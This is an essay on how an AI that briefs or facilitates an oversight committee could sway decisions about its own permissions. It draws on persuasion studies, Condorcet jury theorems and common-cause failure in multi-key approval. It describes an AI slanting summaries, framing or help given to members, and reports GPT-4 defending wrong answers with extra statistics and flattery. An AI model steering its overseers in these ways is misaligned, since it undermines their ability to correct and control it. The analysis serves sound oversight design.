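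The facilitator may also decide whether members hear its figures before or after they give their own views. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who exchange reports through an AI that holds the company's forecast. Each manager knows the local conditions and privately wants a stronger or weaker response than the company does. If the AI reveals a high forecast first, a manager with moderate views can gain by claiming to want a stronger response, because the colleague will then adjust towards it. The reports become less informative even though the AI passes them on unchanged. In some cases, the managers report local conditions honestly if the AI releases the forecast after their reports, but not if it does so earlier. This result is theoretical, and the paper does not test it with an experiment.

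### Whose words the group adopts

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI agents settle on a shared way of describing something. They paired participants at random for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were.

A small number of AI agents helped the groups converge. When agents made up an eighth of the participants, the final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in groups of people only. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23 percent less alike, because neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. Agreement recovered when agents made up three quarters, but the groups then described the shape the way the agents did. They listed triangles and squares, while groups of people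 only tended to describe something like a sitting rabbit.

The agents influenced the group's vocabulary earlier than its ideas. When they were a third of the participants, they contributed 61 percent of the words in the final descriptions. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gave in as it became the group's usual wording. A smaller version of the same model had less influence, which suggests that models more capable than those in this experiment could have more.

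One AI advising five members would be a sixth of the group, close to the proportion at which agents helped people agree in their own terms. But it might do far more than a sixth of the talking. In the first charity study, Gemini wrote more than four fifths of the words in its discussions. Describing a shape is also very different from deciding what an AI may do, because nobody gains or loses from the words used for a shape. On the committee, it could matter whether the minutes call the engineers' checks "human review" or "approval delay". Both terms are accurate, and after a few meetings the members may use whichever one the AI chose.

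### Wording an option and giving reasons for it

Researchers have more direct evidence on how wording affects individual choices. In the two experiments in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), 529 people chose among recommendations that came with short AI-written explanations. The researchers had verified that one option was more sustainable. When the explanation only stated this, people chose that option no more often than chance would predict. When it described a good consequence of choosing the option, or other people choosing it, the odds of participants choosing it roughly doubled.

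Doubling the odds raises a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. If wording did this to each of five members voting independently, the chance of majority approval would rise from 50 to 79 percent. Committee members who discuss a decision for an hour would probably be harder to sway. Still, the result is partial evidence against Koralus's point that reliable framing effects are hard to find. But an AI that adds a consequence or mentions what other people do is adding a claim as well as changing the wording. For example, a briefing might truthfully add that most companies of this size already let an AI release its own changes. Members would then need to ask whether those companies had the same safeguards and whether the policy had worked.

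An adviser who gives the committee all the data can also offer an explanation of it. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment in which one person proposed an explanation of objective information to another. The explanations shifted beliefs, and they were more persuasive when they fitted the facts. The proposers anticipated this and tailored their explanations to the facts.

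Checking an explanation against the data may not protect the committee very well. Suppose the AI's failure rate doubled in March, when the engineers were short-staffed and the AI also began working on a harder part of the software. If the AI blames the staff shortage, every figure will fit. The figures would also fit the explanation that the AI can't yet handle the harder work, which would be a reason not to expand its permissions. A member who has read only the first explanation may not think of the second.

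The clearest evidence on written reasons comes from an experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

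Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria. When the AI objected on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. A committee could be vulnerable in the same way, because it can check the record to see whether an outage happened, but deciding whether the AI is ready for more autonomy is largely a matter of judgement.

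Following the AI more often would be fine if its reasons led to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study covering 3,002 decisions, found that evaluators did better with AI than without it, but no better with reasons than with bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newest version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who read the reasons overrode the AI less often when it was wrong and rejected more entries that a panel of experts would have kept.

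In one contrary result, evaluators who clicked around the AI's advice more were more likely to overrule it when it recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, especially if they had a rationale to examine. Close reading may help people find mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked for reasons to justify their view.

Lane and colleagues point out that a language model's rationale is text generated by the same process as its recommendation, and may not describe how the model reached it. But a committee still needs reasons. If the AI recommended expanding its own permissions without giving any, members could check only the conclusion. They would probably learn more from specific claims, such as how many changes the engineers rejected last quarter, than from a fluent page about the AI's growing maturity.

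### Help with members' own arguments

Members may also use the AI to prepare what they say. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer asked people to write a message expressing an opinion, then showed them a ChatGPT revision that was more positive or more negative than the original. The revisions substantially influenced what people wrote, and those who started with a negative opinion resisted less. The researchers chose the direction of each revision, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would make messages more positive or negative unprompted. But if Carla asked the AI to tidy up a sharp memo about its failures and it returned a milder one, she might send that version and believe it was hers.

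The AI could also help some members more than others. Suppose Ana asks for the case for expansion and gets four pages with figures on every hour it would save, while Eve asks for the case for a pause and gets one page of general principles about audits. This could happen without the AI intending it, because its records cover its past work in detail but not what an audit would have found. The other members wouldn't see the difference in help and would think Ana had prepared better.

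Research on one-to-one persuasion gives some idea of how valuable this kind of help could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement with political positions, the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

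The AI's advantage came from giving people more information more quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. Speed would matter less in a briefing that members read a week before the vote, since a human author could also write ten pages in time. It could matter a great deal in a live discussion if only some members had the AI supplying replies.

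The researchers had told those systems to persuade, but an AI can behave persuasively without such an instruction, as Walsh explains in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. A study followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answers, GPT-4 tended to defend its original conclusion with more statistics. If they kept pressing, it added apologies, flattery and reassurance, and then a wider range of arguments, usually without changing its conclusion.

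Like an oversight committee, the consultants were trying to check the AI's work, though GPT-4 is an old model. A longer defence is a reasonable reply to someone who asks for more justification if the conclusion is right, but GPT-4 also gave one when it was wrong. A member who judged the AI's confidence by how thoroughly it answered objections could become more confident with each question, whether or not the original answer was good.

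### Experts, regular contact and an AI with a stake

None of these studies tested people whose job is to oversee an AI. The experts in the competition study knew about evaluating social enterprises, and the consultants knew about business, but their expertise didn't obviously protect them. In the political conversations, the AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank only from 7.0 to 5.4 points when the people they talked to knew more about the topic. An overseer who knows how the AI works and has seen it fail might be harder to sway, but that is a guess.

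The studies were also short, whereas a committee may work with the same AI for years, and its members could learn to recognise the AI's habits. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, people who talked to an AI persuader became less persuaded as the session went on, possibly because they got used to its style. But in the shape-description game, people gave in to the AI agents' wording over 40 rounds. Neither study tested an AI that also learns from every meeting which arguments Carla finds convincing and how long Ben will keep arguing.

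In all these experiments, people were deciding about something other than the AI. If the decision were about the AI's own permissions, members might discount its advice, and the AI might have more reason to slant it. An experiment could separate these effects by using the same facilitator and transcript summaries for two sets of groups, one deciding on the AI's permissions and the other on an ordinary software purchase. Members deciding on the AI's permissions would probably be wary of an open recommendation from it. They may be less suspicious of its summary of what Dan said last month, because the summary seems to record Dan's opinion, not the AI's.

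## When every member relies on the same briefing

The best-known reason to expect a committee to decide better than its members would alone is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that members make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, one member may fall for a weak argument, but it seems unlikely that three out of five will make the same mistake. The assumption is usually false when everyone has read the same briefing, so a committee whose AI shapes what members read and hear has less reason to trust its vote.

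### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether expanding the AI's permissions would cause a serious outage within a year. An odd number of members, *n*, vote on it. Each is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Their errors are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

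Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members are right. This probability rises towards 1 as the committee grows. If each member is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 76 percent of the time, a majority of seven 80 percent and a majority of fifteen 89 percent. In a crowd, even a tiny edge is enough. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time have a 98 percent chance of a correct majority.

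This is the same arithmetic that made fifteen members easier to sway than five. It also makes a large committee do worse than a small one if each member is right less than half the time.

The other conditions matter too. If Ana and Eve vote differently because Ana wants faster releases and Eve wants a safer system, neither is making an error for the others to correct. Adding less accurate members can also make a committee's decisions worse. If one member is right 80 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of the three would be right only 74 percent of the time.

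### Members who never talk to each other

Committee members who don't influence one another can still make the same mistakes. A committee could put its five members in separate rooms, forbid them to talk and collect secret ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against concluding that their votes are therefore statistically independent. If all five read the same misleading briefing, they would tend to be wrong together. An outsider who learned that Ana was wrong would have a reason to suspect the briefing, and so to expect that Ben was wrong too.

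Shared evidence is one such common cause. The encyclopedia also lists shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. Five engineers with the same training might overlook the same kind of fault even if they had never met.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's jury theorem. The original theorem assumes that the truth affects each vote directly, as if every juror had inspected the crime scene from a different angle. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects a single body of evidence, which then affects all the votes. A juror is competent if they are likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal reader would. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal reader would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

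Evidence can mislead without containing anything false. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The jurors may reason well about the hair and still convict the wrong person.

Their main result is that, as members join, the majority becomes almost certain to interpret the evidence correctly, but its chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For example, suppose the briefing supports the correct answer 70 percent of the time, and each member draws the conclusion it supports 87.5 percent of the time. A member can be right by interpreting a good briefing correctly or by misinterpreting a misleading one, so each is right with probability 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.65. That is the same individual accuracy as before, but the committees do much worse:

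| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, same briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 68% |
| 5 | 76% | 69% |
| 7 | 80% | 70% |
| 15 | 89% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

Unanimity is also much less reassuring. If both answers were equally likely at the start and all five members agreed, they would be right about 96 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but 70 percent of the time if they had read the same briefing. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires 95 percent certainty and the evidence can't supply it, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't provide that certainty.

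The model assumes that each member is more likely than not to interpret any given body of evidence correctly. That could fail for a dense technical briefing that most people misread, and adding members would then make the committee more likely to be wrong, even if the evidence was good. The limit also applies only to members who have no source besides the briefing. If Dan calls an engineer who has worked with the AI for a year, he brings in evidence from outside it.

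### Following an adviser

Members usually know something before they open the briefing, and they may sometimes follow the AI's recommendation and sometimes their own judgement. Philip Boland and colleagues modelled this in 1989 with an opinion leader whose judgement each voter copies with some probability.

In one version, five members are each right 65 percent of the time on their own, and a non-voting adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Each member copies the adviser half the time, at random. This raises each member's accuracy to 67.5 percent, so each has a good reason to copy. But the committee's accuracy falls from 76 to 73 percent. With fifteen members, it falls from 89 to 72 percent.

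The damage occurs when the adviser is wrong. A member is then right only if they don't copy the adviser, which happens half the time, and also judge correctly, which happens 65 percent of the time. Each member is therefore right only 0.5 × 65 = 32.5 percent of the time, so most members are wrong at once. To keep that figure above half, each member would have to copy the adviser less than about 23 percent of the time. Above that level, a very large committee is wrong almost every time the adviser is.

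According to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right even when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is small enough. Pivato extends this result to many other voting rules, and to groups whose members discuss the question first, provided that nobody is too influential in the discussion. An AI that briefs every member would probably be too influential, and we can infer little about a group of five from results about large groups.

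Estlund argues that deference need not undermine Condorcet's theorem. In his main example, an opinion leader who doesn't vote is right 80 percent of the time. Two voters would each be right 55 percent of the time on their own, but are each right 60 percent of the time when they partly defer to the leader. Both are right 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so whether one is right is still independent of whether the other is. If the same were true of all five members of a committee, the accuracy of their majority vote would rise from 59 to 68 percent.

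Voters can defer to a shared source and remain independent only if they are good at choosing when to defer. Estlund imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten, but is no better than chance at picking which three to reject. That kind of deference violates independence. Deference might not violate it if the voter can detect the newspaper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it. Suppose a leader is right 70 percent of the time, and voters agree with the leader 70 percent of the time. If they choose at random when to agree, they will be right 58 percent of the time. To keep their errors independent, they would have to use their own judgement to be right at least 70 percent of the time.

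The defence is weaker than Estlund thought. People who defer to a good adviser are usually right more often when the adviser is right. Learning that Ana was right therefore makes it more likely that the adviser was right, and so that Ben was too. For their errors to be independent overall, something has to offset this, for example by making Ben less likely to catch the adviser's mistake if Ana has caught it. Estlund found it hard to imagine what would produce such an offset in real voting, but the second set of figures he gave to avoid one also contains one. When the adviser is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so both would be right in 25 percent of those cases if their votes were independent there. In his figures, both are right in only 23.75 percent.

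A committee can still gain from selective deference when its members are not perfectly independent. Suppose the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and each of five members accepts 80 percent of its correct recommendations but only half of its wrong ones. If the members' errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote is right 81 percent of the time, more often than the adviser or any single member. If the members also accepted 80 percent of the wrong recommendations, the vote would be right only 68 percent of the time. The committee's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether members can tell when the AI is wrong, and a briefing that contains only the AI's reasons may not help them do that.

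### An experiment with a shared expert

Kawamura and Vlaseros tested how people combine their own information with an expert's. A computer hid a prize in a blue or a yellow box, and a committee voted by majority on which box to open. Each member got a private clue that was right 65 percent of the time. Everyone also saw the same public clue, which represented the expert's information and was right 70 percent of the time. Members knew both figures but couldn't talk or abstain, and all of them earned money when the committee was right.

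Six committees of seven and six of fifteen each played sixty rounds with the same members. After every round, members saw the right answer and the vote count. Other committees played with private clues only. The instructions never used the word "expert", Kawamura and Vlaseros's term for a public clue more accurate than the private ones.

In theory, the members could settle into either of two equilibria, meaning patterns of voting in which nobody could do better by changing only their own vote. In the obedient equilibrium, everyone follows the expert. No single member can change the result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. The committee is then right 70 percent of the time, whatever its size.

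The efficient equilibrium uses the private clues as well as the expert. Having everyone vote for their own clue isn't an equilibrium. If the other six members of a committee of seven do so, the seventh vote matters only when they split 3–3. Their clues then cancel out, and the seventh member does better to follow the expert, which is right 70 percent of the time, than a private clue that is right 65 percent of the time. But if too many members follow the expert, the committee loses the information in their clues. In the efficient equilibrium, members whose clue conflicts with the expert vote for their own clue about 94 percent of the time in a committee of seven and 97 percent in a committee of fifteen. The committees are then right 80.3 and 88.8 percent of the time, only slightly better than they could do with no expert.

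The real committees were much closer to obedience:

| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Members voted for their own clue when it conflicted with the expert | 35% | 31% |
| Majority matched the expert | 97.8% | 100% |
| Majority would match the expert in the efficient equilibrium | 67% | 67% |
| Committee was right, with expert | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Committee was right, without expert | 70.0% | 82.8% |

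For committees of fifteen, the loss of almost thirteen percentage points was statistically significant, although only three committees of that size played without the expert. For committees of seven, the difference was not significant, partly because the committees of seven without an expert played badly. Their members had no information except their own clue, yet they voted against it about 15 percent of the time. If members had always followed their clues, these committees would have been right in 79.7 percent of rounds.

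Sixty rounds of feedback barely changed how people voted. They were not even voting in the way that was best given how everyone else voted. When most members lean towards the expert, a close vote means that many private clues must have pointed the other way. A member whose own clue also conflicts with the expert should therefore vote for that clue.

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran more committees of fifteen to find out why the expert had so much influence. In some, they removed the expert's public clue from the screen and told people once, at the start, that the prize would be in the blue box 70 percent of the time. The information was equivalent, but members voted for their own conflicting clue 60 percent of the time instead of 31. Even so, the majority chose the blue box in 92 percent of rounds. In other committees, the public clue was right only 60 percent of the time, and members voted for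 their own conflicting clue 82 percent of the time. So people followed the expert mainly because it was more accurate than their own clue, not just because it gave them something to coordinate on.

The clearest evidence came from a paid questionnaire that asked whether a computer should cast all fifteen votes according to the public clue, or cast each vote according to that member's private clue. When the public clue came from an expert that was right 70 percent of the time, the private clues were the better choice, because a majority vote based on them would be right 89 percent of the time. Only 40 percent of people who had played with the expert on screen chose the private clues. A second version of the question used the less accurate public clue. People who answered both versions correctly voted with their private clue 46 percent of the time when it conflicted with the public one, compared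 with 21 percent for everyone else.

Kawamura and Vlaseros conclude that most people severely underestimate how much a group gains by combining its members' information. Most people vote as if they were choosing only for themselves between a private clue that is right 65 percent of the time and an expert who is right 70 percent of the time. The people who understand the benefit of combining information are in the minority and can't change the result by themselves. They seem to know this, since only 29 percent of them expected most of their committee to choose the private clues over the expert.

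A committee of five has less to lose, because without the expert, its members' clues would make it right at most 76 percent of the time. Its members could also talk to each other. But an AI's briefing comes without an accuracy figure, and members who find it well written may assume it is right much more than 70 percent of the time.

### What discussion can add

If seven members of one of these committees shared their clues, they could be right about 82 percent of the time. They would have to follow the majority of the clues, except when that majority was only 4–3 and the expert disagreed with it. Experiments suggest that people are fairly good at this kind of sharing.

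Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, gave each member of a three-person committee a clue that was right 60 percent of the time. Members sent one another a message, red or blue, and then voted. Everyone earned money if the committee was right, but each member also got a bonus for voting red, even if red was wrong. This tempts people to take the bonus and leave the others to get the answer right. With the larger of the two bonuses tested, standard theory predicts that under majority rule the messages will be worthless and everyone will vote red.

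Most people reported their clues truthfully and voted with the majority of the messages, and the committees made better decisions than the theory predicted. Breitmoser and Valasek think this happened because people overestimate how much a clue reveals and how likely their own vote is to matter, so honesty seems more worthwhile than it is. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv had also found in 2011 that committees share more information than theory predicts.

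These results look more encouraging than those of Alsobay and colleagues, whose groups began with a shared leaning towards the wrong city. Breitmoser and Valasek's committees had no shared clue to rely on, so they are less like a committee that has just read a persuasive briefing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that discussion spreads each member's sources to all the others, which makes the members more alike but better informed. If all five members know only what is in the briefing, they can exchange only their interpretations of it. Comparing interpretations can correct a member's misreading of the briefing but not misleading evidence in it.

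How members speak and vote could also matter. Kawamura and Vlaseros mention an experiment by Angela Hung and Charles Plott in which people voted one after another, and some ignored their own information to follow earlier voters. They also cite Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, who found that people tend to misreport what they know when their reputations are at stake. Eve may be less willing to mention a half-formed doubt if the AI will record it in the minutes.

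### When following the AI is right

All of this depends on the AI being only slightly more accurate than the members. If it is much more accurate, the committee will make the fewest mistakes by following the AI instead of its own judgement.

Kawamura and Vlaseros calculate where the line falls for members who vote without talking. They should always follow the expert if its accuracy is at least

*R* / (1 + *R*), where *R* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power (*n* + 1)/2.

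*R* is the combined strength of the fewest private clues that could outvote the expert's supporters. In a committee of five, that is three clues. If each is right 65 percent of the time, three that agree give odds of about 6.4 to 1, as strong as an expert who is right 86 percent of the time. The equivalent expert accuracy is 92 percent for a committee of seven and above 99 percent for a committee of fifteen.

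Members who share their clues openly should sometimes overrule an expert who is right more often than they are. Five clues that all agree are as reliable as an expert who is right 96 percent of the time. If the expert is less accurate than that, members do best by following the expert unless enough of their clues disagree. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If five members follow it unless at least four of their own clues point the other way, they will be right 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they always follow it and 76 percent if they ignore it.

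These figures assume that both answers are equally likely and that the AI is equally accurate whichever is true. Decisions about its own permissions may not fit those assumptions. If 90 out of 100 proposed expansions would be safe, an AI that recommended all of them would be right 90 percent of the time, but its recommendations would not help the committee identify the 10 unsafe ones. The committee therefore needs to know how often the AI has recommended against expansions that would have been unsafe. The AI's record on ordinary software questions is only weak evidence of this, because it has no stake in most of them.

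A committee could start checking whether its members judge independently by counting how often they all agree. Five people who are each right 65 percent of the time, with independent errors, would be unanimous in about 12 percent of votes, compared with about 51 percent in the example with the shared briefing. But frequent unanimity doesn't prove that members rely on the same source, since five independent people who were each right 95 percent of the time would be unanimous even more often.

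Counting how often members are wrong together helps to separate these explanations. If errors were independent and each member were 65 percent accurate, any two members would both be wrong in about 12 percent of decisions, compared with 24 percent in the shared-briefing example. Over forty decisions, that is roughly five joint mistakes instead of ten. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size for one pair, but a committee of five has ten pairs to compare.

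The committee could also check how often the AI was right when its recommendation conflicted with a member's opinion before reading the briefing. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time and the member 65 percent, the AI will be right in only 56 percent of these conflicts. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time instead, it will be right in 91 percent of them. The AI's record in these conflicts is more useful than its overall record, which includes many easy questions that everyone would have got right.

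All these checks except counting unanimous votes require the committee to learn the right answer eventually. It can do that for a forecast of next month's failures. This is harder for decisions about the AI's permissions, because if the committee refuses to expand them, it never finds out whether the expansion would have been safe.

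## Approvals that need several people and fail together

If three people must each consent before an AI's permissions expand, nobody can expand them by bribing, threatening or rushing just one. Suppose an outsider has a 2 percent chance of corrupting each person, and corrupting one doesn't make it easier to corrupt another. The outsider would corrupt all three about once in 125,000 attempts. The three don't have to be experts for this to work, as long as they have different weaknesses.

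The rule offers much less protection against a mistake that all three people share. Three honest people who have read the same misleading briefing may all consent, each a little reassured that the other two also have to agree.

### What the keyholders have to know

Proposals for controlling powerful AI borrow multi-key rules from fields such as nuclear security, but they ask keyholders to judge very different things.

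Some proposals apply two-party control to a model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model. Before approving a transfer, each approver has to know whether it was scheduled and whether the person asking has the authority to make it. A human can check both without a briefing from the AI.

Another use of multi-person approval is to prevent a small group from seizing power with AI's help. People who attempt coups have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. An AI that did the work of these people would remove those chances to refuse, and requiring several people to authorise its most dangerous uses would restore a few of them. This assumes that the people authorising a request can recognise when it is illegitimate. They probably could if someone asked the AI to rig an election, but perhaps not if the request were one technical change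 among thousands.

Several approvals may also form one layer of a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which each safeguard has holes but a danger gets through only where all the holes line up. This works if the holes are in different places. Approvers who know only what the AI has told them are likely to have the same blind spots when they judge whether it is safe to expand the AI's permissions.

### Three keyholders and one briefing

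Suppose the proposed expansion is unsafe, so every keyholder ought to refuse. In 5 percent of such cases the briefing is misleading, possibly without containing a false sentence, and each keyholder then approves with probability 0.9. In the other 95 percent the briefing makes the danger reasonably clear, and each approves with probability 0.1, through haste or inattention. Each keyholder's overall chance of wrongly approving is

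0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

If these errors were independent, all three would wrongly approve with probability 0.14³, or about 0.27 percent. But the keyholders read the same briefing, so the calculation has to treat the misleading and clear briefings separately:

0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0365 + 0.0010 = 0.0374.

That is about 3.7 percent, nearly fourteen times as high. With five keyholders the gap is much wider:

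| Keyholders | All wrongly approve, independent errors | All wrongly approve, same briefing | Errors the last keyholder catches, same briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 86% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 3.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 3.3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 3.0% | 10% |

The last column shows what share of the unsafe expansions approved by all earlier keyholders the next keyholder stops. This share would stay at 86 percent if errors were independent. It falls because each wrong approval makes it more likely that the briefing was misleading. After two wrong approvals, that likelihood is 81 percent, and a third person who reads the briefing will probably approve too.

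A committee whose keyholders shared a briefing would need 28 of them to be as safe as three independent keyholders, but it would then reject almost every safe expansion. If each keyholder independently approved a safe expansion 90 percent of the time, three would all approve it 73 percent of the time, five 59 percent and 28 only 5 percent. Halving the share of misleading briefings, from 5 to 2.5 percent, would protect a three-key committee about as well as adding six keyholders, without the extra refusals.

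Requiring unanimity improved the evidence in Alonso and Câmara's model, but it doesn't here, because these keyholders read whatever they receive and the 5 percent stays the same no matter how many keyholders there are.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers met this problem in hardware long before anyone raised it for AI committees. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail at once.

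Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause, which produces the failure, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to it. For the keyholders, the root cause might be a test too short to detect slow data corruption, and the coupling factor is that they all rely on the same account of that test. Fixing the root cause helps even if there is only one keyholder, but removing the coupling factor helps only when there are several.

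The most widely used way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that come from common causes. Take two pressure sensors, either of which can shut down a plant. Each develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and engineers test both at intervals of length τ. The average probability that neither works when the plant needs them is roughly

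((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The first term covers separate failures that overlap, and the second covers common causes. If λτ is 0.02, a single sensor is out about 1 percent of the time, and two independent sensors are both out about 0.013 percent of the time. If β is 5 percent, the figure for both rises to 0.062 percent. Common causes then account for about four fifths of the time both sensors are out, even though they cause a twentieth of each sensor's failures.

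Rausand and Lundteigen compare this with three sensors, any two of which can shut down the plant. This changes the first term, which covers independent failures. The second term, which covers common-cause failures, stays the same because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. Adding sensors or changing the voting rule can therefore reduce only the risk from independent failures, which was already small.

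Engineers following the international safety standard IEC 61508 typically arrive at a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. A 1987 checklist by Humphreys, which scores features such as separation, similarity and training, gives 30 percent to a system with the worst score on every feature. In the keyholder example, the misleading briefing accounts for 4.5 percentage points of each person's 14 percent error rate, or 32 percent of it. The example's numbers are invented, but keyholders who have the same briefing, employer and training would not score well on separation. Each new keyholder still reduces the risk slightly, because each has a one in ten chance of resisting a misleading briefing, whereas the beta-factor model would predict that the risk levels off.

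Analysts also have to decide which components could fail together. According to a report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts who model nuclear risk usually look for groups of redundant components within one system. A committee that did the same might worry about its keyholders and forget the internal auditor, who sits outside the approval process but reads the same briefing.

A committee also cannot establish from experience that its keyholders fail independently. To be 95 percent confident that three keyholders all approve an unsafe expansion no more than 0.27 percent of the time, it would need to see them stop about 1,100 unsafe expansions in a row. Similarly, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, no feasible experiment can justify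 assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption at lower levels of reliability. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. They then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

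Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Programs from the two universities failed together, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

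These students had no misleading briefing. They shared a specification, but Knight and Leveson had corrected it after an earlier experiment and didn't think it caused the shared errors. One explanation they give is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. If so, keyholders with separate sources could still overlook the same danger. For example, five people might all ask about crashes without anyone asking about data that becomes corrupted over several weeks.

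Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently would suggest, not that it is pointless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were both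 ambiguous and hard.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times in the million cases, while a group of three failed an average of 131 times. But the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The remaining groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program. How much voting protected a group depended on whether two of its three programs tended to fail on the same cases.

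### A different AI for each keyholder

A committee could try to keep keyholders from making the same mistake by giving each one a briefing from a different company's AI. The briefings would probably look different, but that is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) likewise argues that measuring how much AI-written programs differ in form doesn't show whether they fail on the same inputs.

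*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A committee that bought the best AI from each of three companies might therefore get less variety than it expected.

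These percentages don't translate directly into approvals, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two keyholders who are both wrong necessarily agree. The more relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same proposals. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this in a simulation of hiring, in which each firm used a language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' preferences had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible screener would turn down, so not all of this agreement was error.

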